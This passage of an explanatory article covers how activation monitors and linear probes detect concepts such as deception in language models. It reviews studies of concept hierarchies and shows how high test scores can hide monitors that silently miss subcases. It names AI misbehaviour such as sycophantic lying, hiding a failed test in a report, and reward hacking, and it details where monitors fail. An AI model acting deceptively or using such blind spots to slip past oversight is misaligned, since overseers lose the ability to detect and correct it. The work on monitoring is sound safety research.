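# Concept hierarchies in language models and the special cases that activation monitors miss

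## What is a concept hierarchy, and how does a monitor read a model's activations?

A concept hierarchy arranges concepts by kind. For example, an owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal. Language models learn many such relations from their training text. An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a language model. It takes the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text, as input and raises a flag when they resemble a pattern associated with something unwanted, such as deception or a harmful request. Developers often train a monitor on a broad concept and trust it to cover the narrower concepts under it, but it sometimes misses them, and the usual test scores can hide the failure.

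The common alternative is to have a second language model review the first one's actions and writing, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Confidence in this kind of monitoring is falling. *Technical primer* (UK AISI, 2026), published on 2 December by the British government's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It adds that many monitoring techniques are new, that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood", and that some of the most useful ones could degrade. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), published the same day, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute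 tracked these properties during its pre-deployment tests.

A day later Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *Interpretability team priorities update*, in which Lindsey (2026) writes that more of a model's thinking may now happen without appearing in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising the steps, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that techniques that inspect activations directly are now more urgent. An interpretability team has a stake in that conclusion, though half of the evidence comes from a competitor reporting on its own model.

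### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises every token's list using information from the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026, *What are They Thinking?*). A 100-token message therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

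A monitor typically uses a small part of a model's activations, often from a single layer. Abdelwahab and colleagues tried two ways of reducing a text to one activation, taking the last token's, which encodes the whole text up to that point, and averaging over all the tokens. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool that translates activations into prose because the raw lists of numbers are "opaque to a human reader".

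What makes the numbers usable is a regularity that researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space. The hypothesis, as the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) gives it, is that models encode high-level concepts as such directions. How far an activation extends along the direction for French can then indicate how strongly French is present. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a compact formal version:

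h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept. On this view, the activation at the end of a French sentence about a frightened owl is roughly the sum of an owl vector, a fear vector, a French vector, and much else.

Some of the best-known evidence comes from subtracting one word's vector from another's. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats the classic example, in which the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen". The subtraction cancels what the two words in each pair have in common and leaves the difference in gender.

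Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object that the hypothesis is really a family of claims. The subtraction example concerns a vector that one can add to an activation. The claim that some weighted sum of the activation's numbers recovers a word's gender is separate, and concerns a set of weights. In Llama-3-8B the vector and the weights would both be lists of 4,096 numbers, so they are easy to confuse, but they change in different ways when the coordinates of the space change. A monitor needs only the weighted sum, so its weights can work well on the examples at hand without matching the vector by which the model adds the concept.

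Linearity also does not guarantee that one direction is enough to represent a concept. Yao and colleagues cite the days of the week and the months of the year, which models represent in circles, and a circle requires two dimensions. Only experiments can show whether all kinds of deception lie along a single direction.

### Kinds of bird and kinds of deception

The links in a concept hierarchy are is-a relations. Every owl is a bird, but most birds are not owls. Every bird is an animal, so every owl is an animal too. Linguists call the general term the hypernym and the specific one the hyponym. In work on monitors, the corresponding terms are "general concept" and "subcase".

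The usual reference for everyday hierarchies is WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller and colleagues began at Princeton University in the 1980s. It groups words into sets of synonyms and links each set to more general ones. For example, it connects owl to animal through bird of prey, bird, vertebrate and chordate, which is more steps than most people would use. Researchers studying language models can take thousands of is-a pairs from WordNet instead of inventing their own.

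Safety concepts also form chains. Sycophantic lying is a kind of lying, and lying is a kind of deception. A model lies sycophantically when it says something false because the listener would like to hear it, such as telling a novelist that a weak draft is ready for publication. Deception also includes concealment, such as leaving a failed test out of a report in which every sentence is true. The text in these two examples has almost nothing in common except that both are deceptive, so a deception monitor has to detect that general concept.

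There is no standard reference like WordNet for these cases, so researchers draw up their own lists of subcases. People can disagree about what belongs on them, for example whether a literally true but misleading answer counts as a lie. So when a monitor fails on a subcase, the problem may lie in the list as well as the monitor.

### How a linear probe works

The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

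score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The monitor flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. For an activation of only three numbers, x = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (1, 0, 2) and b = −1, the score is 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 2. Many probes then convert the score to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), which turns a score of 2 into 0.88 and a score of 0 into 0.5.

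Abdelwahab and colleagues trained such a probe for ambition and ran it on layer 13 of Llama-3-8B while feeding the model a story word by word. The probe's output rose above their threshold of 0.5 when new words implied ambition, and fell again once the story turned to something else. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. A prompted language model could also detect ambition, but running it for many concepts at once would take too much computation. It would also classify only the text, which helps little when the text is deceptive.

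Training a probe requires labelled examples. For the ambition probe, Abdelwahab and colleagues had GPT-4o write pairs of sentences with the same structure, one with ambition and one without. For example, "I aim to reach a million followers this year" was paired with "I need the followers to see this". The pairing matters because a probe will use any difference between the two groups, including accidental ones such as length or tone. The ambition dataset had 11,854 examples, and the team used 70% of them for training. As a control, they also trained probes on randomised labels, where accuracy should drop sharply if the original probe depended on a real link between activations and concept.

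Given the labelled activations, there are two standard ways to find w. The difference-of-means method averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire's researchers used this method on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking. A model is reward hacking when it games the measure of success instead of doing the task.

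Logistic regression instead adjusts w and b step by step, so that the squeezed score moves towards 1 on the positive examples and towards 0 on the negative ones. It often separates the training data better, but its direction can be less faithful to the concept. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain that if the direction for truth is not at right angles to the direction for an unrelated feature that varies in the data, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference and no longer points along truth. In their experiments on true and false statements, difference-of-means probes classified about as accurately, and their directions had more causal influence on the model's output. For test data that resembles the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct the difference-of-means probe for this interference by multiplying by the inverse of the data's covariance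 matrix.

Either way, the weights depend entirely on the examples. If a training set for deception contains lies but no concealment, μ⁺ is the average of lies only. Sparse autoencoders are networks that avoid this dependence by learning a large dictionary of directions without labels, but nobody can choose in advance which concepts the dictionary will contain.

### Why a high score can hide a useless alarm

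Researchers most often grade a probe by its AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes for faulty tool use, explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.0. AUROC doesn't depend on how common true cases are in the test set, which makes it useful for comparing models.

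AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an operator has to pick one. On a service with a million harmless messages a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms a day. A stricter measure is recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of true cases that score above a threshold chosen so that, say, 1% of harmless texts do too. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) notes that this number can matter more than AUROC where monitoring is costly.

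A monitor can have a high AUROC and still have zero recall at a low false-positive rate. Suppose it scores 1,000 harmless texts and 100 deceptive ones. Fifty of the harmless texts, perhaps passages of fiction about liars, score higher than every deceptive text, and the other 950 score lower than every deceptive text. A random deceptive text then scores higher than a random harmless one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. But a 1% false-positive rate allows only ten harmless texts to be flagged, so the threshold has to be above the scores of all the deceptive texts, and recall is zero.

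Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, observed something close to this when testing a monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an AI agent reads. The monitor predicted from activations whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out that goal at least once.

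Part of the gap arises because Gao computed AUROC over single attempts but applied the alarm budget to whole cases, and the agent had ten attempts at each case. If each safe attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts are independent, a case with ten safe attempts has a 40% chance of at least one, so the threshold must be far stricter. The sample also had slightly fewer than the 40 positive cases that Gao had required in advance. The gap was smaller on a benchmark of high-stakes user inputs, where a monitor that combined activations with features of the visible text reached an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of cases at the 5% threshold. In two of the four settings, activation monitors substantially improved detection at low false-positive rates, and Gao does not conclude that they fail in general.

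Setting a trustworthy threshold also requires data. By the formula Gao uses, it takes at least 59 independent harmless examples to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false alarm rate under 5%, and at least 299 for a rate under 1%.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is also more informative than AUROC when a probe is used outside the setting it was trained in. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares probes trained on the monitored model with probes transferred from other models. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful content, recall at a 10% false-positive rate was 82.0% for the first kind and 55.4% for the transferred probes, a wider gap than in AUROC. This result concerns transfer between models, not the transfer between subcases that a monitor for a general concept needs.

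### Silent misses

A silent miss is a subcase that a monitor fails to flag while its overall test score stays high. The arithmetic makes such misses easy to overlook. Take a test set with 100 cases of deception, of which 90 are lies and 10 are concealment. Suppose the monitor scores every lie above every harmless text but cannot tell concealment from harmless text at all. The AUROC of the whole set is the average of the subcases' AUROCs, weighted by their shares of the true cases:

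0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

Switching to recall does not help by itself. At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor catches all of the lies and about 1% of the concealment, so overall recall is about 90%. Only measuring recall separately for concealment would expose the problem. If the test set contains no concealment because the same people wrote the training and test examples from the same list, both scores are perfect.

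Early research on truth probes found a failure of this kind. According to Marks and Tegmark, Levinstein and Herrmann noted in 2023 that Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes did not generalise to statements containing "not", even though a false statement containing that word is still false. The probes may have learned a feature that only correlated with truth in their training data.

When the training examples for a monitor of a general concept cover only some of the concept's subcases, two questions arise. The first is what share of cases from the remaining subcases the monitor will flag at a false-positive rate its operator can accept. The second is whether the test results would show that this share is low, if it is. The answer to the first depends on what the activations for an unseen subcase have in common with those for the subcases in the training set, and so on how the model encodes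 that both are kinds of the same thing.

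## How do language models encode that one thing is a kind of another?

Language models learn to predict the next token and aren't explicitly taught that an owl is a bird, so researchers have to work out from the models' vectors how they encode this relation. The best-known proposal is that the vector for a kind of animal equals the vector for animal plus a second vector at right angles to it. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* and tested it on more than 900 WordNet categories.

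### A vector for "animal"

Park and colleagues study the model's final step, where it picks the next token. After the last layer, the model has one vector for the text so far and a fixed vector, called the unembedding vector, for each token in its vocabulary. It takes the dot product of the text's vector with each unembedding vector, and a higher dot product makes that token more likely. Adding a vector to the text's vector therefore favours tokens whose unembedding vectors point the same way as the added vector.

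They define a concept vector by the effect of adding it. Adding the animal vector should make animal words more likely without affecting anything that can vary independently of animals, such as whether the text is in French. It also should not change the relative probabilities of different kinds of animal. If it favoured "dog" over "cat", it would be a vector for some blend of animal and dog.

The balance requirement means that the animal vector has exactly the same dot product with "cat", "dog" and every other animal word, and, once the origin of the space is set correctly, a dot product of zero with every non-animal word. Park and colleagues expect training to produce only dot products that cluster closely around these two values. They use the non-zero value to set the vector's length. Each concept then has a length as well as a direction, so one can add and subtract concepts.

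Now take mammals. Every mammal word is an animal word, so it has the full dot product with the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that, if vectors meeting their definition exist for both concepts, the mammal vector extends exactly as far along the animal direction as the animal vector itself does. What remains after subtracting animal from mammal is then at right angles to animal:

v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0

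For example, in three dimensions, let animal be (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 1, 0) and bird (2, 0, 1). Subtracting animal from mammal leaves (0, 1, 0), and subtracting it from bird leaves (0, 0, 1). Both differences are orthogonal (at right angles) to animal. Mammal and bird are still similar because both contain the whole animal vector. Their cosine similarity is 4/5, where 1 means two vectors have the same direction and 0 means they are orthogonal. The proof extends to longer chains, where the step from animal to mammal is orthogonal to the step from mammal to dog.

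If kinds of deception had this structure in the layers that monitors read, a probe along the direction for deception in general would give them all the same score.

### The test on WordNet

To estimate these vectors, Park and colleagues first had to choose coordinates, because the model's probabilities stay the same under many different stretchings of the space. They used a standard transformation called whitening, which subtracts the vocabulary's average vector and rescales the space so that the vocabulary spreads equally in all directions:

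g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here γ(y) is the original unembedding vector of token y, E[γ] is the average over the vocabulary and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix.

For each WordNet category, they collected all the words below it, including plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with about 256,000 tokens, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. For each one, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, an old technique for separating groups, to look for a direction along which the category's words bunch together, well away from other words.

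In their most telling check, Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and then measured how far the held-out 30% extended along it, on a scale where 1 means full membership and 0 means none. The held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When the team shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also dropped to about 0. Results for Llama-3-8B were largely similar.

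They also added the difference between two parent vectors to the text's vector and measured how the log odds between pairs of words changed. Moving from plant towards animal raised the log odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170, while the log odds of a reptile word over a mammal word fell by 0.06. Moving from fluid to solid raised the log odds of a solid word over a fluid word by 9.83, and the log odds between words from two subcategories, crystal and food, changed by 0.38.

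Individual word pairs varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation for reptiles and mammals was 1.22, so the odds between a particular reptile and a particular mammal often changed by a factor of three or more, in either direction. The experiment also provides little evidence about how the model behaves on real text. It measures the same geometry a second time, because the change in log odds depends only on dot products between the added vector and the vocabulary vectors, and is the same for any text.

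Finally, Park and colleagues measured the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. The cosine was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, as the proof requires.

### Right angles are cheap

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this orthogonality is "a trivial consequence" of whitening and the large number of dimensions. They ran the original code on word lists that form no hierarchy. Words for joy came out roughly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. The same pattern appeared with five nonsense categories of about a hundred random objects each, and with an untrained unembedding matrix of random numbers.

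The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in magnitude. For Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, that is 0.022, which puts the vectors just over one degree from a right angle. Whitening also pushes the vocabulary's vectors apart. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make them all exactly orthogonal, so any invented hierarchy would pass the test.

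The critique illustrates this with a vocabulary of six letters, a to f. Suppose that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is the kind of blegg called a "lant". Let each letter's vector have length 1 and be orthogonal to the others, and let the blegg vector be the average of its three letters. The dot product of blegg with lant is then 1/3, and so is the dot product of blegg with itself. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, so lant is blegg plus an orthogonal refinement, although both categories are meaningless. (The critique writes the blegg vector as the sum of the letters, for which this equation fails. Using the average repairs the example.)

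Park and colleagues represent the set of alternatives {mammal, bird, fish} as a triangle with the three concept vectors at its corners, and report that the words in each category gather near that category's corner. Golechha and colleagues point out that nonsense categories form such shapes too.

Park and colleagues had included controls that partly address this. In one, they replaced the true parent with a randomly chosen category. Near-orthogonality in many dimensions would not keep the cosine near zero here, because subtracting one unrelated vector from another gives a difference that points partly away from the vector subtracted. If the two vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, the cosine between the difference and the subtracted vector is −0.71. The team found values far from zero for random parents, so having many dimensions is not enough to pass the test.

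However, overlapping word lists are enough to produce a cosine near zero, as the bleggs show. Park and colleagues had noticed this because their shuffled vectors also gave cosines near zero. To remove the overlap, they drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category. The cosine then stayed near zero for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones, roughly nine times the typical size for random vectors.

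The figure arises because about 30% of the words used to estimate the mammal vector are now missing from the sample for animal. With shuffled vectors, a missing word is unrelated to the animal vector, so the mammal vector extends only about 70% as far along it as it should. With the real vectors, a missing mammal word still extends the full distance. The control therefore depends on the same property as the test on held-out words.

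The right angle is therefore weak evidence, and the shared component is much stronger evidence. Unseen animal words extend along the animal vector, and sibling categories such as mammal and bird have similar vectors, but not when Park and colleagues shuffled the embeddings. Random categories also have refinements at right angles, but their members share no component that carries over to new members. A monitor for a general concept needs such a component. However, the controls do not explain away the result for joy and sadness. Golechha and colleagues reasonably object that a geometry in which opposites look unrelated is a poor basis for steering a model in both directions.

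### How word counts can produce a hierarchy

Two derivations suggest where the shared component, if it is real, might come from. Park and colleagues derive the geometry from what concept vectors are supposed to do. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives much the same geometry from counts of which words appear near each other.

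They start with a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would suggest:

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j both appear within a short window of text, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words were independent. M is 0 for a pair of words that appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 for a pair that appear together three times as often as that.

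Nava and Wyart next compare M with WordNet, where "tree" is one step from "plant" and two from "organism". "Tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism", and on average M falls off roughly exponentially as the number of steps grows. For their example, a small hierarchy of organisms, they use the curve f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps. The curve gives 0.57 for words one step apart, 0.17 for two and 0.014 for four, falling by a factor of about 3.4 with each step.

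Word2vec, an early method that learns a single vector for each word from co-occurrence, links the M values to vectors. Earlier work showed that its vectors come approximately from the leading eigenvectors of the table of M values. Each eigenvector gives every word a positive or negative number, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the variation among the word vectors lies along it. Ranking the eigenvalues therefore shows which distinctions between words account for the most variation.

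Organism, at the top of the example tree, has two children, plant and animal. Under plant are flower and tree, and under animal are bird and fish. Putting the fitted curve into the table for these seven words gives the following leading eigenvectors:

| Distinction | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| None: all seven words have the same sign | 3.5 |
| Plant, flower, tree against animal, bird, fish | 2.7 |
| Flower against tree | 1.8 |
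| Bird against fish | 1.8 |

The broad split between plants and animals comes first because more words support it. If the plant words are given +1 and the animal words −1, flower has the same sign as plant and tree, which it often appears with, so they reinforce it. Only its weak links to the animal words count against it. If instead bird is given +1 and fish −1, every other word in the tree is equally far from both, so the two contributions cancel and no word outside the pair reinforces the split. In a deeper tree, the kinds of bird and fish would add some support, but less than the broad split gets from the whole plant and animal branches.

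Nava and Wyart prove this for any complete binary tree in which M is positive and falls with distance. The main split of a larger branch has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of a smaller branch's main split, a pattern they call hierarchical splitting geometry. In theory, splits at the same level have equal eigenvalues, so the noisy counts in real data can mix the bird–fish split with the flower–tree split.

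Because of this blending, the tests compare groups of eigenvectors instead of single ones. Nava and Wyart built word2vec vectors with 2,048 dimensions, to match Gemma 2B, and sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each root word. They used only unambiguous nouns that are single tokens in Gemma. For each tree, they measured the overlap between the top k eigenvectors implied by the fitted curve and the top k computed from the actual vectors. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated directions score k/15 on average, or 0.27 when k is 4.

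For both word2vec and Gemma's unembedding vectors, the overlap in the trees under "organism" and "cognition" was well above the overlap for the same vectors with shuffled labels. The same was true for the other words with enough descendants to form such trees. Gemma's results were similar with and without whitening, so whitening cannot be the source of this pattern, though it may contribute to the right angles.

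Nava and Wyart then repeated Park and colleagues' measurement on vectors constructed from the fitted curve alone, without a language model. The differences between child and parent were again nearly orthogonal to the parent, and shuffled parents gave clearly different values. On this account, the hierarchy in the vectors is real, but the model can produce it without a special mechanism for is-a relations.

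That would matter for safety concepts. Vectors that follow co-occurrence place two kinds of deception close together when people write about them in similar contexts, whether or not that matches a developer's definition. Lying and fraud probably share many contexts, but leaving a failed test out of a report may appear in contexts closer to ordinary writing about software. Nava and Wyart do not test this. Their theory applies to word2vec, and they leave open how it extends to language model training and to words whose meaning depends on context.

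### The middle layers

All of this concerns vocabulary vectors, which are the same in every text. Activation monitors usually read an earlier layer, where the activation for "bird" depends on the words before it. Park and colleagues note that their method of choosing coordinates works only for the final layer.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They built hierarchies in five domains: locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms. Many entries are names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth, which a method based on single vocabulary items cannot handle.

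Given the text "Osaka is part of", they take the activation at the last token of "Osaka" in a middle layer and approximate what the model does from there with a linear map to the activation for "Japan" in a later layer:

R(s) = Ws + b

The team estimates the matrix W by measuring how the later activation responds to tiny changes in the earlier one, averaged over many examples. They then run the map backwards to turn the parent's activation, here Japan's, into a direction in the space of child activations. This direction serves as a prototype for "part of Japan". To classify a new child, they take the dot product of its activation with each parent's prototype and choose the parent with the largest result, so each prototype acts as a linear probe for its parent. Each domain and each level of the hierarchy has a separate map.

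The training and test examples came from different branches. For locations, the team trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa, so the map used to produce the prototype for Japan was trained without any places in Asia. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method picked the right parent for 52% of research topics, 68% of locations, 72% of organisms, 89% of persons and 93% of organisations.

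Averaging the activations of a parent's children, much as a difference-of-means probe averages its positive examples, reached only 29% to 47%. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes, reached 36% to 72%, but it had an advantage because its training data included some of the test data. The activations contained more information about the parent than these simpler methods recovered, so a weak result from one kind of probe does not show that the information is missing.

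Sakata and colleagues also tested whether the directions influence what the model predicts. In the prompt "Paris is part of", they edited the activation of "Paris" at every layer by subtracting the prototype for France and adding the one for Germany. They counted the edit as successful if Germany became more probable than France. The same kind of edit succeeded in changing Hank Aaron from a baseball player to a soccer player, but failed to change LeBron James from a basketball player to a tennis player.

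The next table compares the four models on the examples that all of them answered correctly beforehand. The first number in each cell is the share of children assigned to the right parent, and the second is the share of successful edits.

| Model | Locations | Topics | Persons | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
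| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

Prototypes can identify an organism's parent without capturing what the model uses to make its predictions. In the largest model, Qwen3 14B, the prototypes identified the parent of 80% of organisms, but editing along them changed the prediction only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the features behind that model's predictions may not be linear.

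Both measures peaked when the team limited the backward map to about 150 to 250 dimensions. The models' activations have roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions, so the hierarchy takes up a small part of the space, though far more than a single direction.

These dimensions differ between domains. A map trained on one domain often still identified parents fairly well in another, but edits based on it mostly stopped working, and for some pairs of domains almost never succeeded. The parts of the activation that the maps read also overlapped less between domains than within one.

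The arrangement of the prototypes, however, looks similar across domains. They cluster by branch, with African places together and Asian places together, and within a branch they separate by level. To compare these arrangements without matching individual points, Sakata and colleagues used topological data analysis, which summarises features such as clusters and loops in a cloud of points. The average distance between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from sources such as film reviews and programming questions. Some of this gap may come from the processing, because the hierarchical points are prototypes, which have gone through the backward map and an averaging step, while the nouns are raw activations.

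Even if the similarity is real, it would not directly help a probe, because a probe's weights point to one part of the space, and two hierarchies can have the same shape but lie in different parts.

Using Llama 3.1 8B, the method assigned Leping, a city in China, to India but correctly placed it in Eastern Asia. It correctly assigned dolphin to the cetaceans but then placed it among the fish. Since each level has its own map, a correct answer about the narrow category does not guarantee a correct answer about the broad one. The dolphin error is harmless, but people worry that monitors will fail in the same way, with the detector for the general concept getting a case wrong even though the activation identifies the subcase.

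### Up and down the hierarchy

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot capture which of two words is more general. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested whether activations capture this.

One study took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations (synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms), plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put them into neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected". It then tested whether linear probes could identify the relation from the activations of Pythia-70M, GPT-2 or Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, accuracy averaged over the layers was 91% for antonyms, 80% for hyponyms, 72% for synonyms and 66% for hypernyms. The information was spread over the middle layers without a sharp peak.

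Diera and Scherp then swapped the two words in each pair and changed the correct label to match, so that hypernym pairs became hyponym pairs and vice versa. Across the three models, accuracy fell by 7 to 9 percentage points for pairs that had started as hypernyms and by 24 to 29 points for pairs that had started as hyponyms. In Llama, the second drop was from 89% to 65%. They conclude that the models favour hypernymy and do not represent the two directions of the relation evenly.

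The asymmetry appears in all three models, but that reading of it is open to doubt. After the swap, the correct answer for a former hyponym pair is "hypernym", which was already the harder label for the probe. The larger drop could therefore mean that hypernymy is hard to recognise in unfamiliar pairs. The paper's examples are also inconsistent about which order counts as hypernymy. One table lists dog followed by animal as a hypernym pair, while the description of the swap gives that label to a sentence with animal first.

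A second experiment used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few active dictionary entries, called latents. For each relation in Llama, Diera and Scherp selected the 256 of 32,768 latents with the largest weights in a probe. Copying these latents' values for a relation into sentences about unrelated words switched the probe's answer to hypernymy in a net 69% of cases and to hyponymy in 75%. Copying randomly chosen latents had less than a tenth of the effect.

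Removing the latents had a more uneven effect, shrinking the probe's margin in favour of the right answer by 0.94 standard units for hyponymy but only 0.18 for hypernymy. Diera and Scherp infer that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly, so other latents make up for the missing ones, while hyponymy depends on a compact set. The share of examples in which the probe's answer changed from right to wrong differed much less, at 41% for hyponymy and 35% for hypernymy. The interventions had weak or unstable effects in the two smaller models. The experiment measured only the probe's decisions, not what the model wrote.

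This experiment also differs from monitoring in that both words were in the text, and the probe had to recognise the relation between them. A deception monitor has to detect the general concept from the special case alone, in a misleading report that probably contains neither "deception" nor "concealment". A model can redundantly encode that "animal" is more general than "dog" without the animal direction being active every time the text mentions a dog.

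### From owls to deception

None of these four studies tested a safety concept. They mostly used nouns and names, with some verbs and adjectives, and some of their examples don't involve one thing being a kind of another. Osaka is a part of Japan, for instance, and Babe Ruth is an individual baseball player. The organism hierarchies are the closest to those that matter for monitors.

Researchers can estimate the vector for bird from a list of bird words, but there is no such list for concealment, because a report that hides a failed test can use the same words as an honest one. Golechha and colleagues point out that the original formalism, based on pairs such as "king" and "queen", gives no clear way to define sycophancy or truthfulness. Park and colleagues' newer version doesn't need pairs, but it still needs a set of words for every concept.

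Sakata and colleagues kept only relations that the model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, which makes sense for studying how a model encodes what it knows. But for a disputed case such as an omission, a model may not encode the answer that a developer has in mind. Even if it does, what it encodes when it classifies a described omission may differ from what is active while it leaves something out itself.

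The studies make it reasonable to look for a component that the subcases of deception share. A right angle between the direction for deception and the step from deception to concealment would be weak evidence of one, because nonsense categories also produce right angles. Stronger evidence would be a direction estimated from lies that also separated concealment from honest text.

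## When should a probe for a general concept fire on a subcase it never saw?

Whether a probe trained on lies also flags concealment depends on how much the two have in common and how high the alarm threshold is. We can calculate this dependence in a toy model, using numbers chosen for simple arithmetic rather than measured in any language model.

Suppose that the average activation for subcase i is

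μᵢ = γg + σsᵢ

Here g is a direction that all the subcases share, sᵢ is a direction specific to subcase i, and γ and σ are their strengths. The directions are orthogonal and have length 1, much like the earlier picture of a mammal as an animal plus a refinement. Harmless text has an average activation of zero. Activations for individual texts are normally distributed around their group's average, with the same standard deviation τ in every direction.

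Models like this are older than activation monitors. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) and *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) study why classifiers fail in new environments, using Gaussian models in which some features have the same average in every environment and the averages of others change.

### The calculation

Because harmless text averages zero, the weights of a difference-of-means probe are simply the average activation of its positive examples. If those examples are split equally between K subcases, the weights are

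w = γg + (σ/K)(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K)

The average score of a subcase is the dot product of w with its average activation. This is γ² + σ²/K for a trained subcase but only γ² for a new one, because w has no component along the new subcase's own direction.

The noise in the scores has a standard deviation of τ times the length of w, which is √(γ² + σ²/K). Dividing each average score by this noise gives d, the number of standard deviations between the subcase's average and that of harmless text:

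d(trained) = √(γ² + σ²/K) / τ

d(new) = γ² / (τ√(γ² + σ²/K))

If scores are normally distributed, 1% of harmless texts score more than 2.326 standard deviations above their average, so we set the threshold there. Recall is then Φ(d − 2.326), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. The AUROC is Φ(d/√2), a textbook result that Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) use in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* to explain how probes transfer. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two noisy scores.

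With γ = 1, σ = 2, τ = 0.5 and two training subcases, the length of w is √(1 + 4/2) = 1.732. For a trained subcase, d is 1.732/0.5 = 3.464, and recall is Φ(1.138), or 87%. For a new subcase, d is 1/(0.5 × 1.732) = 1.155, recall is Φ(−1.171), or 12%, and AUROC is Φ(0.816) = 0.79.

| Trained subcases (K) | Recall, trained | Recall, new | AUROC, trained | AUROC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 8% | 1.00 | 0.74 |
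| 2 | 87% | 12% | 0.99 | 0.79 |
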